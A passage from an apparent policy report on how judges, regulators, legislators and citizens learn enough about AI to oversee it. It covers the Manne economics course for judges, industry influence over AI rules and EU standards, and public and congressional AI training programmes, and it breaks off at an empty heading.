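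The evidence has weaknesses. Some judges seem to have been turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended, so the course may have strengthened a change already under way. This earlier trend disappeared in several of the researchers' checks, but they could not rule it out. They also could not measure long-term effects reliably, and they left out judges who never attended, whose rulings were already following a different trend.

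Even a modest effect on each judge can matter when many judges take the course. Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could account for about a tenth of the judiciary's shift to the right between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They base this on the 40% of appeals judges who attended and a cautious estimate that attending increased conservative voting in economic cases by 5 points.

### Who paid and what they got

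Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. Manne said that he once wrote to eleven major corporations, stressing how the course related to antitrust law, which limits monopolies and mergers, and that each gave the $10,000 he asked for.

The donors did not need the lecturers to say anything false. Ash and colleagues describe all of the course's content as mainstream economics, and Manne invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones. But George Priest, a regular lecturer on the course, noted that the liberals mostly got topics far from their specialities. Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate, usually talked about personal investments. A list of speakers would have looked balanced, but the conservatives taught most of the sessions relevant to the judges' work.

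A course on AI could be one-sided in the same way. Suppose AI companies paid for a week of lectures on how quickly models improve, how expensive they are to test and how often people make worse mistakes than software does. The lectures could all be accurate and still leave a judge reluctant to fault a company for skipping a test. A course run by lawyers for people harmed by AI might cover software mistakes that led to wrongful arrests or stopped benefit payments, which could be just as accurate and make her more willing to fault the company.

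Publishing donors' names would help, but judging by the Manne programme, organisers should also have people with opposing views teach each topic. Public money also poses a problem because the government is a party to many of the cases judges hear. The US judiciary can reduce this problem by training judges through its own education body, the Federal Judicial Center.

### Whether trained judges make better decisions

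A ruling against a regulator might be right or wrong, so the Manne study cannot show whether the judges got better at their job. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, tried to find out by looking at appeals. They reasoned that the losing side, which usually has its own economists, is more likely to appeal if the judge got the economics wrong. Their data covered 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006.

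| Decisions | Number | Share appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge had taken the basic economics course | 97 | 22.7% |
| Judge had not taken it | 617 | 35.5% |
| Simple economic evidence | 492 | 26.2% |
| Complex economic evidence | 222 | 50.5% |

The difference of almost 13 percentage points between the appeal rates of trained and untrained judges exaggerates the effect of the course. The untrained group includes 73 decisions by judges inside the Federal Trade Commission, none of whom had taken the course, and parties appealed 92% of those decisions. Without them, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls to about 28%, 5 points above the rate for trained judges.

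Baye and Wright therefore adjusted for the type of case, who had brought it and which court heard it. After this adjustment, training reduced the chance of an appeal in simple cases by about 11 percentage points, though the evidence was weaker than for the unadjusted difference. They found no benefit in complex cases. A judge's previous experience of antitrust cases made little difference.

Appeals are an imperfect measure, because a party may accept a wrong decision if an appeal costs too much or the judge wrote the decision persuasively. Wright also worked at George Mason University, whose Law and Economics Center ran the course, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, it is plausible that basic training helps only with basic problems. A short course on AI might teach a judge to ask how many photos the police searched. It would be much less likely to prepare her to choose between two computer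 scientists who disagree about whether a company could have made its model safer.

Another reason not to expect too much from a short course is that the Manne judges learned some statistics but did not use more statistical language in their opinions afterwards, and may have used less. They seem to have picked up ideas such as deterrence more easily than methods for weighing data, though the methods are more useful in many AI cases. A course might do better if judges spent most of it working through error rates from real cases.

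### Judges who use AI themselves

Judges have begun to use AI in their work, often without training. In a Northwestern University survey published in 2026, about 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool in their work, and nearly half said their court's administrators had provided no training on AI. In an earlier UNESCO survey of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered AI training. People interested in AI may have been more likely to answer either survey, so the true share of users could be lower.

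In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including fabricated quotations. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Knowing that chatbots invent quotations would have given someone a good reason to check them, but the chambers already had procedures that should have caught the errors.

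Three judges who discussed AI at a conference in November 2026 favoured practical limits on its use by court staff over complete bans (Pemberton, 2026, *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*). The host, Everlaw, sells AI tools to lawyers, so it had a commercial interest in that message. Using AI under such limits may teach judges not to trust an unfamiliar citation, but, as with legislators, it would teach them little about other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition.

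### When only one side can afford an expert

Many lawyers would say that judges don't need to know much about AI, because each side can call experts to expose the other's mistakes and a higher court can correct the judge's own. Economic models of rival experts partly support this view, as long as the experts' interests are opposed and both sides can get the evidence. The faulty orders of 2025 also support it, since lawyers in those cases pointed out the errors within a few weeks.

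A trial judge in Georgia made a similar mistake that year. In a divorce case, the judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that cited two cases that did not exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals, which suspected that AI had invented them, threw the order out, but it could do so only because the wife appealed.

Many people cannot afford to contest a technical claim. Suppose the benefits office's fraud software wrongly flags a claimant, who loses €3,000. Hiring an expert to examine the software for 30 hours at €200 an hour would cost her €6,000, twice what she could win back. If all 495 honest people it flagged shared the bill, each would pay about €12. But they would first have to find one another, and they may not know that software was involved.

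Poor defendants in US criminal cases can ask the court to pay for an expert, but they usually must show why they need one. A defence lawyer who doesn't know that a search of a million photos produces false matches may never make the request. Most US criminal convictions also follow a guilty plea, so in many cases no judge examines the evidence at a trial.

Judges can also appoint their own experts, but they seldom do. No judge did so in the 714 antitrust decisions that Baye and Wright studied, even though about a third of the cases involved complex economic evidence. A judge has to recognise that she doesn't understand the evidence well enough before she will ask for help, and she may worry that a single expert she chooses will in effect decide the case.

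Appeals are a limited safeguard as well. US appeals courts usually overturn a trial judge's decision about expert evidence only if it was clearly unreasonable, so a mistake about an error rate can stand. The appeals courts' own mistakes are even harder to correct, since about 98% of their decisions are final.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' revised draft would help some people who cannot afford an expert, because whoever offers AI evidence would normally have to bring one to defend it. In the robbery case, the prosecution would have to do this. But the same rule could hurt an injured worker who wants to use an AI analysis against a large employer and cannot afford an expert to support it. The draft rule on deepfakes could also disadvantage poorer people. It would require anyone who suspects a fake to produce evidence of fabrication before the court investigates, which may mean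 hiring a forensic specialist.

When both sides can afford experts, the judge can hear each expert's criticisms of the other. In the claimant's case, the office would bring the vendor's figures and she would bring only her own account. If the judge doesn't ask how many honest people the software flags, perhaps nobody will. This is a reason to start training with the judges who hear benefits, housing and bail cases, rather than those who hear disputes between large companies.

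## When the few who understand AI write its rules

Legislators, regulators and judges who know little about AI have to rely on people who know a lot. Many of those people work for AI companies, used to work for them or may want to in the future. The companies clearly have a lot of influence on AI policy, but it is much harder to show that they have captured it, as critics often say.

People use the word "capture" for three different problems, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others. A company can submit so much technical detail to an agency that the company's critics give up. Regulators can come to share the outlook of the people they regulate. And experts, whoever employs them, can end up settling questions that voters and their representatives should decide.

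### Burying regulators in detail

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how a party can gain control of a rule by supplying too much information. US agencies must consider every comment on a proposed rule, and nobody has to keep comments short. As the file grows, groups with little money can no longer afford to read it and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from those who submitted the most. This can happen even if officials are determined to resist pressure and nobody meant to overwhelm anyone. Wagner expected it mainly where technical questions dominate, as they often do with AI.

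To show that this had happened, researchers would need to find that companies send much more material than other groups, that those groups then stop taking part, and that the rule moves towards what the companies wanted. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of the first claim in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information related to AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Comments from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

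Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. But Wagner worried about volume, and comparing comments of the same length removes much of it from the analysis. A company that sent 200 pages would look no different from one that sent ten if both cited sources at the usual rate for their length. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments, and they could not count the phone calls and meetings that Wagner included. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as the companies did, so the companies' own comments are only part of the industry's case.

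The low number of citations could even be a sign of influence. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or on their own authority. An official who knows little about AI might accept a well-known company's word without asking for a source, and then the company wouldn't need to overwhelm her with detail.

### Regulators who think like the industry

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially, which he called cultural capture. In one experiment he cites, Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the experimenters had in effect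 chosen the stars at random. Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank in 2010, when an employee of the bank's own regulator told an executive "No, I'm one of you" after the executive mistook the employee for a consumer protection official.

Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, a point he repeated in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). A regulator always has other reasons for her decision, and some may be good. Engstrom (2013) objects that this kind of capture begins to look like a marketplace of ideas, since almost anyone can claim that their position serves the public interest. An official who agrees with an AI company may simply have heard a convincing argument.

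The best evidence would come from assigning officials to companies at random. An agency could choose half of its inspectors by lot to work inside AI companies for six months, then give all its inspectors the same case files to judge. If those who had worked inside the companies were more lenient, contact with the industry would be the likely cause. That leniency could come from having learned something true about the systems, so the agency would also need to include some files with known faults and see whether these inspectors missed more of them. Ash and colleagues' study of judges who took an economics course came close to the first part of this design, but nobody appears to have tried either part with AI regulators.

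### What policy experts say about AI companies' influence

Without such tests, researchers have mostly asked people who watch policy being made. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the US. None of them worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewers showed them a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI:

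| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as out of date |
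| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose strict rules |
| Information overload | 1 | Many industry comments on NIST's framework for AI risks |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Possible delays to the work of standards bodies |

Information overload came up only once in the interviews, which fits Tran and colleagues' results better than Wagner's theory. Interviewees were much more concerned about who decides what the debate is about. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. Keeping the debate technical can also shut out groups who could contribute to a debate about fairness or working conditions but not to one about how to measure a model's abilities.

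The same staffer said that congressional offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. Some of their experts may hold industry-funded posts, so this could reflect the industry's influence. It could also mean that the offices have learned which rules wouldn't work.

The counts measure how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. Their main worry was that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to say what a captured policy would depart from.

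A more recent study of the industry's influence is more alarming. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 "mechanisms" of capture, found 249 instances, and urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. But they acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their method could not have done so. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they chose from a collection about regulation and industry narratives, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two researchers read each article, and before discussing it they agreed on all the mechanisms in 21 cases and on none in 35. Some of the mechanisms, such as disregarding copyright law, are misconduct but need not involve influence over a regulator.

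### Movement between companies, nonprofits and government

Both studies describe people moving between jobs in government and at AI companies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser and shareholder at the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the AI Act. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, left for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases in the articles they studied: six in the US, three in the UK and one in France. In four of them, an official owned part of a company while in office.

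People also move from companies into government, sometimes by way of a nonprofit. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a research nonprofit and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's testing centre. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Governments get much of their expertise this way, and a ban on hiring from companies would exclude many of the people best able to catch a company's mistakes. But former employees may share their old colleagues' assumptions, including about which risks are serious. People who come from advocacy groups may bring the opposite assumptions.

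To learn whether such moves change decisions, researchers would need to follow everyone who worked on AI policy, rather than just the prominent cases, and compare the decisions of officials who later joined companies with those of similar colleagues who stayed. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024. Some expected it to matter more once governments had rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. The EU now has such rules, so it would be a good place to test that expectation.

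### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The AI Act sets general requirements on risks, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Technical standards turn these requirements into procedures, and a company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a joint committee called JTC 21, which the two organisations set up in 2021, does the drafting.

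Companies have a large share of the seats. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 members of the committee. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025). Civil society had 9%.

More recent figures show how many people take part but not who employs them, so it is unclear whether the balance has changed since January 2025. About 200 people from 22 European countries attended the committee's meeting in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Another meeting, in Stavanger, drew more than 300 experts, and over 1,000 others work on national committees that follow the drafting, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger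 to harmonise AI standards*.

Experts told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry voices kept civil society out of standards-setting. If a charity with four employees sends one of them to committee work for a day a week, it gives up 5% of its staff time, while the same day is a tiny fraction of a large technology company's. People in the countries concerned can comment on draft standards without joining the committee, but they have to know that the draft exists and be able to understand it.

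Outsiders also find it hard to see who proposed what. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Commission that the committee published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and that all participants had to respect a code of conduct. The group then took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain how it ensures transparency. Minutes would help researchers test for capture by letting them compare companies' proposals with the text the committee adopted. Without minutes, researchers can tell from the 55% figure that companies had an opportunity to shape the standards, but not how they used it.

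The Commission instead put 13 independent experts, many of them academics, in charge of drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models. Around 1,000 participants contributed, including AI companies, campaigners and copyright holders. Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. Pressure from companies could explain this, but the drafters might also have removed demands that went further than the Act.

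### Whether experts should decide

Putting independent academics in charge reduces the risk that a company will write its own rules, but nobody elected the academics either. Robert Dahl made the classic version of this objection in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He thought decisions about nuclear strategy had largely passed from citizens to specialists, a form of what he called guardianship. Dahl argued that governing well takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that specialists have no better claim to moral judgement than anyone else. An expert may know how to estimate the chance of a disaster, but her training doesn't equip her to judge how large a chance is worth accepting, or for what benefit.

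Technical standards can hide political choices. Suppose a committee must decide how suspicious a benefit claim has to look before fraud-detection software flags it. At a low threshold, the software catches 95 of 100 frauds and wrongly flags 495 honest people. At a higher threshold, it catches 80 frauds and wrongly flags 100 honest people. The low threshold therefore flags about 26 more honest people for each extra fraud it catches. If the committee writes the low threshold into a standard, it makes a political choice for every benefits office that follows the standard, and the public may never learn of it.

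Supporters of expert decision-making can reply that the alternatives are often worse. A legislature may take years to pass a law that a committee could update in months, and it could not vote on every setting in every piece of software. Voters can be wrong about basic facts, such as how chatbots produce their answers. They and their representatives can also be manipulated, since a good story can hold their attention as well as evidence does.

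These are strong arguments for delegating technical work, but they don't show that experts should make the final decision. In the fraud example, legislators could decide how many honest people the software may flag for each fraud it catches, and leave the engineers to find a setting that meets that limit. This works only if someone tells the legislators that the trade-off exists. Tran and colleagues borrow from research on science policy the distinction between an issue advocate, who uses evidence to argue for one policy, and an honest broker, who sets out a wider range of options. An honest broker would show the legislators both settings, while an issue advocate might mention only the one she preferred.

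Showing that experts had displaced elected judgement would require evidence that a representative group of citizens, or their elected representatives, would choose differently given the same facts and could not easily reverse the experts' decision. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is only weak evidence of such a difference, because the people who gave less weight to safety were elites in general, not AI experts.

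Many people would accept rule by experts, at least in principle. In a 2023 Pew survey of 24 countries, a median of 58% thought it would be good for experts, rather than elected officials, to make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. But 70% liked the idea of citizens voting directly on major issues, so many people must like both. People also disagree about which experts to trust on AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, some preferred scientific organisations and others preferred AI companies.

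### Why influence does not prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set out what a convincing claim of capture would need. It should give an account of the public interest that other people can test and dispute, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. It should also show that the industry deliberately sought this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They also note that activists or labour unions, as well as companies, could capture a regulator.

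An industry can benefit from a rule without having captured its regulator. A safety law might be good for the public while also helping AI companies by making customers trust their products. Evidence that an industry hoped to capture its regulator doesn't prove capture either. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the agency that regulated railways, because it would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney expected.

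By this standard, the overload Wagner described would not count as capture if nobody intended it, though it could serve the public just as badly. Carpenter and Moss also think capture comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, regulation still does some good, but less than it could.

The EU AI Act looks more like weak capture than strong, if it is capture at all. According to Wei and colleagues, companies opposed regulating general-purpose models in the Act, but lawmakers did so anyway. Companies also tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold for stricter rules. Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms also passed over industry objections, but without enforcement. Companies may still have weakened both laws.

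It is harder to tell whether California's experience was a case of industry capture. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have set safety requirements for very expensive AI models. Google, Meta and OpenAI had lobbied heavily against it, according to The Signal (2024). The lobbying is consistent with capture, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it. Because such prominent AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether the bill would serve the public, it is difficult to show that the veto was against the public interest.

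Newsom then asked a group of experts, with Li among its leaders, to advise on rules for the most advanced models. In September 2025, he signed a narrower law that drew on their report and required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Experts shaped the law, but an elected governor had chosen them and the legislature could have rejected their advice. The researchers' disagreement had also shown the public that there was a choice to make. But when experts are divided, a politician can pick those who already agree with him.

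Accusations of capture can also serve companies' interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make them, and the LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* describes industries that complain of capture to avoid regulation. The worry is still reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the risk of capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator, and adds that lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatens would also try to influence one. But if the likely result is weak capture, the public would still be better off with the regulator than without it. It would then be better to publish minutes and hire experts who don't depend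 on the companies than to give up on regulation.

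## Training programmes for citizens, staff and officials

Most AI training teaches people to get better results from AI tools. Courses that teach people to question AI systems, or to use their powers over those systems, are rarer and reach far fewer people. Organisers usually report how many people signed up or finished. A few controlled studies have measured what people learned, but they did not track whether anyone later used it in a hearing, an inspection or a complaint.

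Training programmes usually leave out what Lund and Teel call participatory governance. This includes knowing whether and how governments regulate AI, whose interests shape it, how the public can hold companies to account, and how to take part, for example by answering a consultation. They consider it the most neglected part of existing AI literacy frameworks. It overlaps heavily with oversight competence.

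### Courses for the public

The University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, probably the best-known public course, in 2018. According to the University of Luxembourg, it takes about 30 hours, covers AI's concepts, uses and limitations, and requires no programming. A Finnish ministry paid to offer it free across the EU, as Digital Watch's *Finland offers AI course for free to EU citizens* reports. The course mainly builds understanding, so someone who finishes it should know that models learn from data, which most Americans in the Searchlight and Tavern survey did not know.

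More than 2 million people had registered for the online course Elements of AI by July 2026, according to Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*, but far fewer finish it. In 2021, the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries* reported 244,902 enrolments in the EU and a completion rate of 15.9%, or about 39,000 people. Czechs have completed it at a higher rate, with 11,498 of the 37,288 who enrolled (31%) earning a certificate, according to *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*.

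The university also said that about 2% of Finns had completed the course. That would be roughly 110,000 people, almost three times the number for the whole EU. Either the EU total left out Finland, or the 2% includes people who enrolled but did not finish.

The British government's AI Skills Boost programme, announced in June 2025, has a much larger target of training 10 million workers by 2030. By January 2026, people had completed 1,001,147 courses, according to the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026). Someone who took five short courses counts five times, so the total does not show that a tenth of the target has been met. It also includes advanced courses in machine learning and courses that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Barclays gave their own employees. The government will not publish a breakdown because the companies consider it commercially sensitive.

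The government gave the UK Parliament a narrower, much lower count of 65,965 learners registered on the programme's website, the AI Skills Hub, by 24 April 2026. The OECD notes that some modules take less than 20 minutes. The programme's stated aims are to help workers adapt, spread the use of AI and raise productivity, so it mostly teaches people to use AI.

### Training for workers

*The U.S. Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* is voluntary guidance for anyone who designs AI training. It defines AI literacy as competencies for using and evaluating AI responsibly, and concentrates on generative AI, such as chatbots. It recommends teaching workers how AI works, where it is useful, how to write good prompts and how to check the results. They should also understand, among other things, that AI can give wrong answers that sound confident.

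However, the Labor Department's framework treats workers almost entirely as users of AI tools. It lists software that produces risk assessments as an aid to decisions, but the person being assessed may well be a worker. Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*, an employment law firm's guide, points out that the framework contains nothing on worker protections or safeguards against discrimination.

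In March 2026, the department launched its own course, "Make America AI-Ready", which is aimed at Americans sceptical of AI, according to Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026). It arrives by text message and takes about ten minutes a day for a week. Text messages can reach people whom online courses miss. NAIAC, a federal advisory committee, warned in *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023) that about 20% of American households had no internet access at home.

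The same committee had asked companies to pay for training that was not tied to their products. The Labor Department's course lists more than a dozen tools, including chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The company Arist says it delivers the course free, with support from Amazon and Meta (Arist, 2026). The department says it is not endorsing any company. In Michigan Public's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026), Craig Holman of the campaign group Public Citizen objects that the list uses public resources to promote private interests.

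Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who reviewed the materials, thought the course was good for its length and praised its advice to verify AI output. But the course links to a video suggesting that people ask a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said it was misleading to tell trainees that the big danger is failing to check facts, when many workers worry about how their managers will use AI. The course ends by asking how often people now use AI and encourages occasional users to use it more. Arist's chief executive says early data show that the course raises usage considerably. If success is measured by usage, a worker who finished the course and decided that a chatbot was wrong for her job would count as a failure.

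### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The EU, by contrast, requires organisations to train their staff. The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) records that the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among people who operate AI for them. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "support the development" of that literacy, and Article 4 now states that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

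The Digital Omnibus, which made the change, explains that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. In return, it requires the European Commission and member states to support organisations' efforts, and the Commission to publish practical examples. A board of national representatives will recommend common objectives.

Article 4 remains a legal duty. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an obligation of means, which requires effort but not a particular result. The old wording also required only best efforts, so the change may be small in practice. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecommunications and other networks, organisations don't need standardised courses, certificates or an AI officer. But it advises them to keep training records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty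 of care, particularly if somebody is harmed.

How much Article 4 helps oversight depends on what organisations teach. Suppose the benefits office shows its caseworkers a 20-minute video on writing prompts. The video would not help them notice that five in six of the people its fraud software flags are honest. Article 4 requires the office to consider the context in which it uses AI and the people it uses AI on, so a regulator could reasonably call the video inadequate. An hour on the software's errors and how claimants can appeal would fit the article much better and would teach oversight competence.

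The duty also covers only the organisation's own use of AI. An inspectorate must train staff who use a chatbot to write reports, but Article 4 does not require it to teach them how to inspect other organisations' systems. The article does not require anyone to train claimants or job applicants either, although the Act's definition of AI literacy includes people affected by AI.

### Training for public officials

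Some governments train their own staff. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector Is Lack* (2026) describes a 20-hour course, taught in five classes, that the School of Government in Brazil's Federal District offers public servants. Its designers kept it short because longer courses compete with work and have higher dropout rates. The course covers risks as well as techniques and teaches public servants that they remain responsible for what the AI produces. But the paper judges the course by productivity, so it can't show whether officials became better at catching errors.

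*'That's a disaster'* (Prakash, 2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates was making an introductory course compulsory for all government employees in 2025. Interest seems lower elsewhere. Robyn Scott, who runs the training platform Apolitical, told a Fortune conference in London that only 17% of the government leaders her company spoke to planned to improve their AI skills. Apolitical sells training to governments, so it has a reason to publicise a low number.

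In 2023, UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, began a European Commission-supported project with the Dutch digital infrastructure regulator to study how national authorities supervise AI and to recommend good practice. This kind of work builds oversight skills more directly than a general course does, because inspectors can learn from how another country handled a similar case.

### Courses and fellowships for Congress

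Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has run a three-day course on AI for congressional staff since 2022. It attracted 24 people in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 26 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*. Stanford HAI reports 28 for 2023.

Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 main sessions totalling 15 and a half hours. Three sessions, on reducing risk, governing AI and updating the law, deal directly with oversight and take up three hours. Others cover chips, robots, energy, classrooms and scientific discovery. Staff therefore gain a broad understanding of AI but learn only a modest amount about overseeing it, though a session on health care could also teach them what to ask about a medical product.

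Fellowships put an expert in a legislator's office for months. TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015. Its *Where They're Serving* lists AI among the subjects of nine of the 15 fellows placed in 2026, one of whom works for the House oversight committee's minority on how the federal government uses technology. The fellows went to offices of both parties. Early-career fellows serve from January to October, so an office loses the expertise when its fellow leaves, unless it hires the fellow or the fellow has taught colleagues.

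The Horizon Fellowship also places technology experts in federal agencies as well as Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, instead trains people who already work there. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes FAI's fellowship for mid-career conservative staff and its network for senior policymakers, which includes dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The aim of such programmes, as the article describes it, is almost exactly oversight competence: teaching people which questions to ask, which answers to distrust and when a seemingly neutral claim has a political stance behind it.

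| Programme | Length | Who pays or delivers | Reported numbers | Mainly builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI | About 30 hours | University of Helsinki and a company; Finnish ministry for the EU offer | Over 2 million registrations | Understanding |
| AI Skills Boost (UK) | From under 20 minutes | Government and industry | 1,001,147 course completions | Skill in use |
| Make America AI-Ready | About 70 minutes | Labor Department and Arist, with Amazon and Meta | Open to anyone with a phone | Skill in use |
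| Stanford's course | Three days | Mainly a foundation, in 2023 | 24 to 32 people a year, 2022 to 2024 | Understanding, some oversight competence |
| TechCongress | January to October for early-career fellows | Donors, but no companies | 15 fellows in 2026 | Oversight competence |

### Who pays for Congress's experts

Critics say that too many of the fellowships have links to the technology industry. Unlike a lobbyist, a fellow works inside the office, helps write questions for hearings and sees drafts. A legislator who would discount a memo from Google might not discount one from her own adviser, even if Google helped pay him.

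Philanthropic funding raises a similar objection. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI. Open Philanthropy had long been concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and critics feared that the fellows it funded would draw attention away from present harms such as biased software. Horizon denied having a policy agenda. A fellow may take catastrophic risk seriously because of the evidence, but an office with no other adviser on AI would have trouble judging whether that was the reason.

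TechCongress has gone furthest to meet these objections. One of its job adverts says that it takes no money from companies, that no donor provides more than 20% of its budget, and that donors have no say in choosing or placing fellows. These are good rules, but five like-minded donors could still supply the whole budget.

Companies can still have a place in the classroom when a programme refuses corporate money. HAI's policy director said in 2023 that his division took none, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary of news coverage. Yet the speakers at the 2026 course included Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, as well as Deborah Raji, who studies how outsiders can audit AI systems. Staff need to hear from people like Huang, but a legislator would learn more from his views on chip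 exports if someone with opposing interests spoke in the same session. Organisers of the Manne economics course for judges often failed to arrange this.

Defenders of the fellowships reply that Congress will not pay for enough experts itself. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly positive, especially if skilled people stay in government afterwards. But he asked why Congress relies on the private sector for "brain power" when it could hire people directly. Many voters think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

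Hiring experts would cost little. TechCongress pays its senior fellows $96,720 a year, according to its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Fifteen people at that rate would cost about $1.45 million, or a quarter of the $6 million that supporters last requested for a new technology office. Fellowships may make such hiring less likely, since an office that gets an expert free has less reason to ask for a budget to hire one.

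There is little public evidence of what the fellows change. TechCongress says it is proud of their "outsized impact", but a list of placements can't show that the offices would have acted differently without them. Offices that ask for an AI expert probably cared about AI already. A fair test would compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

### What controlled studies have found

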